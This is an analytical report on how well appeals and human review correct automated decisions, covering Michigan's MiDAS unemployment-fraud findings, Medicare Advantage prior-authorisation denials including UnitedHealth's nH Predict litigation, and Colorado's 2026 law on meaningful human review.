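
*Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process. The ruling came in a lawsuit against agency officials and the system's contractors. MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to break these wages down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS spread the total equally over the quarter's 13 weeks.

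One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week of one quarter in 2014. She argued that the identical amounts showed that the agency had spread her earnings. It claimed to have overpaid her $362 in each of those weeks, so

overpayment = 13 × 362 = $4,706, and penalty = 4 × 4,706 = $18,824.

Michigan normally charged a penalty of twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500 and four times if it was larger, plus interest of 1% a month.

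Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant intentionally misled the agency. MiDAS tested this with two questions. The first was whether the person had intentionally given false information. The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with answers to choose from such as "I needed the money". Anyone who chose that answer, or said that someone else had filed the claim, received a fraud finding even if they had denied giving false information. Claimants who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, received a fraud finding by default.

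According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the agency's consulting firm, CSG, wanted the software only to recommend decisions, which an examiner would review. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and it recommended spreading earnings when better information was missing. It advised the agency to tell claimants clearly that the questionnaire concerned fraud. The agency's new form did not do so, and it did not warn that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

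### Why few people appealed

Claimants had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. Figures in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) suggest that claimants appealed about 7% of fraud findings. Appeals resolved 4,955 findings, and claimants did not appeal another 62,784.

Appeals usually succeeded. The state's auditor found that, on appeal, judges upheld 8% of the computer's fraud findings, reversed or dismissed 64%, and sent 22% back to the agency, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*. Even if claimants had won all but 8% of the 4,955 appeals, they would have overturned less than 7% of all the findings.

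Many people did not know there was anything to appeal. For claimants who had chosen electronic communication, MiDAS posted the questionnaire to an online account and sent a generic email that asked them to check the account but did not mention fraud. MiDAS searched up to six years of records, so some of these people had stopped claiming long before and had little reason to log in. Those who had chosen letters could miss them after moving house, because MiDAS kept sending letters to addresses from which the post office had already returned mail.

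The findings were hard to understand. MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number, often under different case numbers, and neither referred to the other. One explained the supposed overpayment, and the other accused the person of misleading the agency without explaining why the agency thought this was intentional. The notices also didn't mention that a person with a good reason could appeal late.

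Some claimants could have found out sooner. Someone opened Patti Jo Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. But she had stopped receiving benefits ten months before the questionnaire arrived, and nothing in the emails indicated that she risked a $28,380 penalty.

Jason Doss learned of the accusation in March 2015, when he found that the agency had taken money from his pay. Nearly two years later he still did not know what he was accused of doing, according to Bridge Michigan.

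Appealing on time did not necessarily protect people's money either. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman promptly challenged a demand for $19,910. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015 before reconsidering the case. The agency declared its findings void in September and later returned his money. Judges also faced a backlog of appeals of all kinds, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

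### The state looks again

In November 2015 the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment schemes, reported that Michigan's process violated federal law. Its objections included the use of spread earnings and the lack of staff to assess whether claimants had acted intentionally. Federal officials told the state to re-examine all of the roughly 60,000 cases, according to WDET's *Levin* (2016). The governor's office replied that state law did not let it reopen cases more than a year old. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, said the Department had told him the state could reopen older cases that it had not handled under federal rules.

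By December 2016 the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). That rate covered only the first batch of cases, though headlines applied it to the whole system. The final rate was lower.

The full review covered every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. Agency staff checked whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had tried to commit fraud. The reversal counts below are calculated from percentages the Michigan Talent Investment Agency published in August 2017.

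| Original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversal rate | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed no longer owed the penalty but might still owe the overpayment. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

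The reviewers also worked under rules that favoured claimants. If the agency had averaged someone's wages, the reviewers reversed the fraud finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't cooperate, so some people who had committed fraud probably benefited. But the agency was reviewing its own findings, and an outside reviewer might have rejected some of the roughly 18,700 that it upheld.

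### Did the investigators help?

Cases that went to an investigator were reversed about half as often as those the computer resolved alone. The two groups contained different kinds of cases, so this difference is not good evidence that involving a person halved the errors.

Cases did not go to investigators at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Many of the computer's findings were defaults against people who had not replied, and the reviewers overturned every finding based on a failure to reply. A group with more defaults would therefore have a higher reversal rate even if its other findings were just as good.

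This difference alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers reverse all defaults and 40% of other findings, no matter who made them. If defaults make up 75% of the computer's cases and 7% of the investigators' cases, the reversal rates are

The result is 85% for the computer (0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 40%) and about 44% for the investigators (0.07 × 100% + 0.93 × 40%).

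These rates match the ones Michigan reported, even though the investigators in this example judge cases no better than the software does. In reality, investigators may have prevented some defaults by contacting claimants and getting an answer. That would be a real benefit, but it would come from reaching people rather than from better judgement. To separate the two effects, the agency would have had to assign cases at random.

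It is also unclear which findings were automated. In the federal litigation, the agency estimated that only 14.8% of its findings might have resulted from what the claimants called "auto-adjudication", but its own review classed 64% of the cases as resolved by computer. Software or an employee could carry out most stages of a case, so many cases involved both. For example, an employee entered Hyon Pak's old questionnaire answers and opened his cases, and about four hours later the software closed them with fraud findings. One employee swore that she had decided the cases herself, and another testified that she saw no sign of automation.

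Still, the review gives good reason to doubt that adding a person fixes a faulty process. About 9,900 fraud findings were reversed despite an investigator's involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. All other reasons combined led to reversal in only about 13% of the staff-involved cases reviewed by then. The staff had started with the same unreliable wage figures as the software.

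When employees made the fraud finding themselves, they used the same decision rules that the agency had given MiDAS. One rule treated a failure to answer questions as proof of intent, so an employee who followed it would find fraud even if the claimant had never seen the questions.

Michelle Davison's case shows how little a human decision could add. In October 2014 MiDAS sent a questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived. The post office returned another notice from that address in November. In December she called the agency and gave the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody resent the questionnaire. In January 2015 an employee found that she had committed fraud, and a manager approved the decision. Davison won a late appeal in May 2017.

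### Bauserman and the long wait for compensation

Claimants sued the agency's officials in federal court in April 2015, in a case called *Zynda*. Four months later the agency switched off the automated fraud findings. Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 the court approved an agreement halting collection until staff had reviewed each case. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes the final settlement, in which the agency promised to send fraud findings by post as well as email, to match wages to particular weeks, and to delay collection during appeals. Michigan has also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

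The review led to refunds of $20.8 million, but a refund does not compensate someone for years without the money. Bauserman sued the agency for damages in state court in September 2015. The state argued that he had filed too late, and an appeals court agreed in 2017. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month time limit ran from the day the agency first took a person's property, not from the earlier fraud finding. The ruling allowed Bauserman's claim to proceed. It also limited the case to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022).

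That date excluded many people. The Hill reports that the state collected $57 million in penalties, wages and tax refunds in the year to March 2015. Almost everyone whose money the state first took during that year was too late to join. People whose notices had not reached them before the appeal deadline also had little chance of meeting the deadline for a lawsuit.

The state then argued that Bauserman could not claim damages because unemployment law already offered remedies, such as appeals. The Supreme Court rejected this argument four to three in July 2022. It held that people can claim money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. An appeal could correct a benefits decision but could not compensate someone for losing property without a fair hearing. Two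 of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed damages, but would have refused them in this case.

The parties agreed to settle for $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, with payments due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bauserman had filed the lawsuit more than eight years earlier. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people were to share the money, an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost.

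MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency had initially estimated that the automated findings affected more than 40,000 people. At most about 8% of them, therefore, shared in the settlement. Many of the others had never paid anything because the agency accused them but never collected, while some had received refunds but no compensation for the harm the accusation caused in the meantime.

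That harm could include bankruptcy. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, told Pluta (2023) that the agency had intervened in 1,100 bankruptcies to oppose claimants. A correction could also fail to reach the claimant. In October 2016 the agency mailed Kristen Mendyk a notice that it had reconsidered her case, but the letter came back undelivered. Six months later, in her bankruptcy, she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, although she maintained in the later lawsuit that she had misreported her wages by mistake.

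Mendyk, Cahoo and Cole were among five people who sought to sue the contractors and officials on behalf of all 67,740 people on the state's list. The federal judge found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures were unfair, but refused in December 2020 to let the case proceed as a class action because claimants had suffered from different faults in the system and some might have known about the accusations in time. The three women had also not listed the lawsuit among their assets in their bankruptcies, which counted against them as representatives.

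## Appeals against denied care in Medicare Advantage

Michigan had to review nearly 63,000 of its unchallenged fraud findings to learn how many were wrong. Medicare Advantage, a US health benefit, has much better records. Insurers report their denials and appeals to the federal government every year, and federal inspectors have checked a random sample of denials, including some that nobody appealed. Together, these figures roughly indicate how many wrong decisions an appeal scheme leaves in place.

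Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Those who choose Medicare Advantage, about 33 million people in 2024, get their benefits through a private insurer. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer can make more money by refusing expensive care.

### From a request to an independent reviewer

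Prior authorisation means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Almost all members need it for some services, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) describes a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome whose insurer refused to cover a walker costing about $112 because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contained no such limit, and the office's doctors concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

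A patient denied care has 65 days to ask the insurer to reconsider, and a doctor or representative can ask on the patient's behalf. Someone who took no part in the original decision must handle the appeal. If the insurer upholds any part of its denial, it must automatically send the file to an independent reviewer, according to *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. WTOP (2025), a guide for patients, wrongly describes this review as something a patient has the right to request.

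This rule dates back to at least the 2007 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. Insurers must also forward a case if they miss their own deadline. C2C Innovative Solutions, which has done the reviews since May 2026, includes a box for this on the case form in its manual (2026). A patient who loses again can go to an administrative law judge and eventually to a federal court, but must request each step.

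For a standard request, the insurer has seven days to decide and 30 days to reconsider, and an independent reviewer has another 30. A patient could therefore wait more than two months for the reviewer's decision. In urgent cases, each stage can take up to 72 hours.

If an insurer stops covering a patient's nursing-home stay, the patient can use a separate, faster appeal that goes straight to an outside reviewer. The patient has to request this review, usually within a day or so of receiving the notice.

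### What happens to 1,000 denials

Insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research group. Uptake was 11.5%, and the reversal rate, counting partial reversals, was 80.7%. For every 1,000 denials,

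appeals = 1,000 × 0.115 = 115,

reversals = 115 × 0.807 ≈ 93, and

cases forwarded to the independent reviewer = 115 − 93 = 22.

The reviewer would probably change no more than one of those 22. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments* reports that the reviewer overturned 3% of the appeals it received in 2022, though that figure covers all kinds of appeals. The scheme therefore changes about 9% of denials, and 885 of every 1,000 patients never appeal.

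Rates of appeal and reversal differ widely among insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9%. Kaiser reversed 51% of the denials its members appealed, and Centene reversed 95.5%.

A higher denial rate also doesn't necessarily mean more denials per member. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three requests per member, compared with one at UnitedHealth. Both companies therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

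KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a 67% reversal rate for standard requests at six large insurers in 2025, which is lower than earlier figures. This may not be a real decline, because the government currently instructs insurers to combine internal and external appeals. If insurers counted each forwarded case as a second appeal, the 2024 figures would give about 94 reversals in 137 appeals, or roughly 68%.

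### How many wrong denials remain

The answer depends almost entirely on how many of the 885 denials that nobody appealed are wrong. They may be wrong as often as the appealed ones. Or patients and doctors may mostly know which denials are worth fighting, in which case the unappealed ones might be wrong only a tenth as often.

The inspectors' file review provides an outside estimate of how many denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The inspectors drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and excluded some that did not fit the study. Coding experts compared the files with the rules. Where the dispute was about medical need, a doctor reviewed the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the inspectors counted the care as necessary. The inspectors estimated that 13% of all denied requests met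 the rules, including some that the insurers later approved. That is 130 in every 1,000, and if they include all 93 reversals, the other 37 requests met the rules but remained denied.

| Assumption | Wrong denials left per 1,000 | Across the 4.1 million denials in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchallenged denials are wrong as often as appealed ones | 714 | 2.9 million |
| Unchallenged denials are wrong a tenth as often | 71 | 290,000 |
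| 13% of all denials are wrong, and appeals corrected 93 of these | 37 | 150,000 |

The lowest figure is probably too low. For it to be right, about 70% of wrongly refused patients must have appealed, compared with 2.5% of those rightly refused (22 of 870). Wrongly refused patients would have to be about 28 times as likely to appeal, which is hard to believe of people who are often old and ill.

Many of the 93 reversals probably did not correct this kind of mistake. A doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal, in which case the insurer was right both to refuse the request at first and to approve it later. If that explains half of the reversals, about 84 wrong denials remain per 1,000.

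Given its sample size, the inspectors' estimate has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, and the denials date from 2019. The inspectors also judged the denials by Medicare's coverage rules, although the government's guidance was too vague for them to say whether insurers could lawfully apply stricter criteria. Still, the estimate shows that the figure of 714 is almost certainly far too high.

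### What automatic forwarding achieves

Without automatic forwarding, few disputes would reach an outside reviewer. In the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplaces for individual insurance, patients have to request external review themselves. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports at least 5,881 external appeals there, equal to 4% of the internal appeals that insurers rejected. At that rate, fewer than one of the 22 Medicare Advantage cases would reach the independent reviewer.

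But most appeals that reach the reviewer fail. It received 165,000 in 2022, and a 3% success rate means that about 5,000 patients won. In New York's external reviews, which patients have to pursue themselves, reviewers overturned 46.7% of 51,394 denials between 2019 and 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*.

The two rates measure different groups of cases. New Yorkers who reach external review have chosen to continue, often with letters from their doctors. In Medicare Advantage, automatic forwarding also brings in hopeless cases and cases with no new evidence, and insurers have already reversed most of the stronger ones.

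That doesn't explain why the Medicare reviewer's reversal rate fell from 7.1% in 2016 to 3% in 2022. Insurers may have become better at applying the rules, or the reviewer may have become more deferential to them. The change of contractor in 2026 might help show which explanation is right, if the new contractor's results differ sharply from its predecessor's.

The greater benefit may come earlier, when the insurer reconsiders its own decision. The insurer knows that an outside reviewer will see every denial it upholds, and the government's quality ratings take into account how often the reviewer agrees with it. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to check their denials more carefully. The 2025 figures fit that explanation. The reversal rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in private plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes,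 and 43% in the ACA marketplaces. Medicaid and marketplace plans don't have automatic outside review, but their members are also younger and need different treatments, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from that review.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

None of these figures shows how many denials involved software, because insurers do not have to report it. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 4.1 million denials as automated decisions. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers disclose how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

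The best-known dispute about software concerns nH Predict, a tool used by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after hospital stays. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the company used the tool in place of medical professionals, overrode patients' own doctors, and knew that the tool had a 90% error rate. According to *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, a summary of the case, the plaintiffs cited the high rate of reversals on appeal as evidence that the tool was inaccurate.

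The plaintiffs wrongly treat the reversal rate on appeal as an error rate. By that reasoning, Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole would have an error rate of about 81%, whether or not they used software.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's side. naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan for patients' discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue. They stopped using it for prior authorisation in May 2023.

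Even on this account, the software can influence the outcome. If it predicts a short stay, the coordinator may schedule an earlier review, so a doctor could end the stay sooner.

In the two sides' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs reply that UnitedHealth makes its nurses and doctors follow the prediction precisely. The Amsterdam appeal court faced much the same question about Uber's staff in Kraków. It would help to know how often naviHealth's doctors let patients stay longer than nH Predict had estimated, and what happened to those doctors.

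A federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement, and how naviHealth evaluated its staff. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data.

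The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is a reason to suspect the software, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and any of the three could have caused the increase.

Puresource News reports that a later study by the federal inspectors found that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing-home denials when patients appealed, compared with 95% across the Medicare Advantage plans studied. If these requests came after May 2023 and UnitedHealth's account is right, nH Predict cannot explain the reversals.

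No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced doctors' judgement. In August 2026 the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and sets a trial-ready date of December 2027.

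### Requiring a clinician to decide

Since January 2024, a doctor or other health professional with expertise relevant to the care has had to review a case before an insurer can deny that care as medically unnecessary. Earlier rules also required review by a clinician but were less specific about expertise. In February 2024, the government issued guidance that insurers could use algorithms to assist their decisions but could not end a patient's care solely because software had predicted a shorter stay.

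The same federal rule bars insurers from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare, and that ban may matter more than who signs the denial. In the inspectors' 2019 sample, many of the wrong denials came from criteria the insurers had added, such as the limit of one cane or walker every five years. A clinician who applies that limit will refuse the walker just as software would. Michigan's employees made the same kind of mistake when they applied the decision rules written for MiDAS.

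There is little sign so far that the rule has reduced denials. Insurers denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, the first year under the rule. They reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in each of those years.

Some insurers had stopped requiring approval for certain services, which could raise the denial rate by removing requests that they nearly always approved. But that would not increase denials per member, which rose from about 12 per 100 members in 2023 to 13 in 2024. The rule may still have prevented a larger increase, and national totals could hide improvements in particular services, such as nursing-home care.

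California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from using software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. Software used to help assess a request must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. It cannot rely solely on data about groups of patients, for example by only comparing the patient with similar past patients.

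California's SB 1120 probably does little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state rules for their plans, just as it overrode most of the claims against UnitedHealth. The law's effect on other Californians is hard to measure. The new federal reporting rules do not cover the state's marketplace plans, because California runs its own marketplace. Neither SB 1120 nor the federal rule sets a minimum time for the clinician's review, so an insurer could technically comply by having a doctor approve the software's recommendations in seconds.

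## Colorado's right to human review

Colorado has tried to specify in law how thorough a human review must be. California's SB 1120 doesn't do this, though it requires a clinician to make the decision before an insurer denies care. Colorado's standard applies when software influences a decision to refuse someone a job, a loan or a home, among other things, and the person asks for a "meaningful human review". The law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, so there are no figures yet on how many people request a review or how often the decision is reversed.

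### The law that never took effect

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's first AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. The law was meant to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Polis had reservations when he signed it, and Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025) quotes his warning that it could create "a complex compliance regime".

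Legislators and interest groups twice failed to agree on changes, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department later intervened, according to AI CERTs.

The replacement, SB 26-189, passed in less than two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law would have taken effect.

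The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists duties of care, risk assessments and notices to the attorney general among the requirements that the new act dropped. Companies must instead tell people that they use software, describe its role after an unfavourable decision, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. An assessment might have found a fault in a hiring tool before the tool rejected anyone, but a review helps only the applicants who ask for one, so the new act depends much more on how many people do. Laws against discrimination still apply, and courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

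### What makes a review meaningful

The signed act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), lets the deployer choose the reviewer, who must meet every requirement in this table.

| The reviewer must | For a rejected job applicant, this means someone who |
|---|---|
| Have authority to approve, modify or override the decision | Can put the applicant back in contention |
| Consider relevant, available primary evidence | Reads the CV and work samples as well as the score |
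| Have training to conduct the review | Knows how to assess both the candidate and the tool |
| Not default to the software's output | Reaches their own view of the candidate |
| Have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors | Would notice if the employer used a tool designed for sales jobs to choose engineers |

The requirement to consider primary evidence may be the most valuable. Weekly pay records, for example, would have exposed the averaged wages that misled Michigan's investigators. But the act covers only "available" evidence, so a reviewer may not have to obtain records that the company does not already have.

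It will be harder to tell whether a reviewer defers to the software, a tendency researchers have studied in experiments. The Colorado Department of Law's first draft of the rules that implement the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required companies to keep timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification for each decision.

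This August draft also called for an independent reviewer. Whenever feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the result, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation.

A revised draft in October clarified that a company could hire an outside reviewer, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The contract had to prevent the company from influencing individual decisions, though the company could still oversee the reviewer's general performance. An outside reviewer may find it easier than an employee would to disagree with a manager, but still has a reason to keep the client happy, and a client that monitors performance will probably notice how often the reviewer overturns its decisions.

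One example in the August draft set a much lower standard. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was too low, then confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. The example is hard to reconcile with the act's requirement to consider primary evidence. In the earlier loan example, such a reviewer could confirm that 150 is less than 160 without discovering the stranger's debt, unless the applicant had pointed it out.

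The rules that the Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 prohibit the use of automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. The October draft allowed tools that only summarise, organise or translate information, which are not decision-making technology under the act. These tools could still affect the result, because a summary may leave out a fact that should change the decision.

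### When software materially influences a decision

The right to review applies only if software "materially influenced" the decision. Under the act, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking candidates or limiting the options. Clerical uses do not count as material influence.

The 2024 law covered output that assisted in a decision and was capable of changing the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the new test is narrower because the output must actually affect the outcome. An applicant could rarely prove this, because that would require knowing what the employer would have done without the software. The rules therefore presume that certain outputs had a material influence and let the company show otherwise.

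In August the department asked the public to choose between two definitions of a trivial factor. Under one, a factor could be important enough to count even if others mattered more. AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade association, argued that this definition would make nearly every model output in a credit decision material, and preferred the other. Both definitions included the presumption, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

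After more than 60 comments, the October draft set out a single framework. It presumed that a person's score had materially influenced a decision if the decision was consistent with the score and the decision-maker had either seen the score or used it to screen information. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted version. Under that version, the presumption seems to apply if the employer reviewed the score before or during the decision. The employer can now use a decision that went against the score as evidence to rebut the presumption.

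The employer can also show that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, expertise and authority. In one example from the adopted rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of this work, but a manager who simply hires the top name on the software's list cannot rebut it.

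Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) adds that a tool may also count if it narrows the information the decision-maker sees, or decides without meaningful human involvement. This would settle the earlier dispute about the recruiter who reads only the software's 20 highest-ranked applications out of 500, because the software has materially influenced what happened to the other 480.

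The presumption should spare applicants the long argument that the Uber drivers had in Amsterdam over human checks. In Colorado, the company has to produce the evidence about its staff, which is fairer because the company keeps the records.

### When a company may refuse a review

Companies must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The adopted rules list factors including the harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, according to National Law Review (2026). A company must justify a refusal with specific evidence.

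The August draft already placed the burden of proof on the company. Its factors also included the company's size, whether the decision was reversible, and how useful examining the evidence would be. It presumed that a review was reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. In its example, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a low-income tenant's lease because of rule violations, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The landlord could refuse a review only by proving that a review was impossible or could not change the result.

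The October draft kept this presumption and gave food, shelter and required medical care as examples of basic needs. It did not list jobs, so a rejected job applicant would probably have to rely on the ordinary factors.

For most employers, the cost should be manageable. If 5% of the 480 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes 30 minutes, the employer needs

480 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 12 hours.

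If everyone asks for a review, the employer needs 240 hours, or 30 working days. Each review takes the same time in both cases, but in the second the employer could more plausibly argue that it has too few reviewers. Employers may therefore find it easiest to refuse reviews when the most people ask for them.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose one of the 480 rejected applicants ranked 140th because the software misread their CV and recorded two years of experience instead of 12. The employer had to give notice before using the software, but a prominent link near the application form was enough.

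The employer must send a fuller disclosure within 30 days of the decision. Under the act, the disclosure must describe the decision and the software's role and explain how to correct data and request a review, but it does not have to give the reasons for the rejection. The August draft would have required employers to state the main reasons specifically. The October draft removed that separate requirement, although some of its examples still referred to "principal reasons".

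The letter might therefore say that software ranked the applications and a recruiter considered the top 20, without mentioning the two years of experience. Federal law normally requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but the job applicant may not know that there is anything to correct.

The applicant can ask for the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The August draft required companies to provide this information immediately online or by phone, and within 10 business days by post or email. The October draft and the adopted rules allow 15 days.

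The applicant would have to request the actual data to find the mistake, and the October draft gave the employer 45 days to provide it. The applicant can then have the 12 years of experience recorded correctly, but the act does not require companies to correct scores, predictions or opinions. Under the August draft, the applicant could also make the employer repeat the decision with the corrected data. That draft goes further than American credit reporting law, which does not require a new decision.

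If the applicant requests a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days of receiving the request. The employer could take up to 75 days after the rejection to give its answer, even if the applicant requests the review on the day the disclosure arrives. If the applicant first waits 45 days for the data, the total could reach 120 days.

By then the employer may well have hired someone else. Under the August draft, companies would have to suspend the original decision during a review "where possible", but an employer that needs to fill a vacancy may say it cannot wait.

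Ranking also makes review harder. The reviewer of a loan refusal can compare the corrected score with the lender's cut-off, but our applicant was rejected because 139 others ranked higher. The reviewer cannot tell from one CV, however carefully they read it, whether the applicant deserved a place in the top 20. They could compare the applicant with the candidate who ranked 20th to see, at least, whether the employer should have considered the application.

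### Enforcement and the xAI case

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company first gets a notice and 60 days to fix it. This notice requirement does not apply to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires on 1 January 2030. An employer that ignored our applicant's request might therefore avoid any penalty by conducting the review within the 60 days.

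The act creates no new private right to sue. An applicant who suspects discrimination can still use existing law, but one who was rejected because of a misread CV and then denied a review depends on the attorney general choosing to enforce the act.

The attorney general will not have much help. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week.

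From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on the number of enforcement actions and the number of companies that failed to correct violations in time. Companies do not have to publish how many people request reviews or how many decisions those reviews change. The attorney general could calculate uptake and the reversal rate, but only by collecting the records that companies must keep for at least three years.

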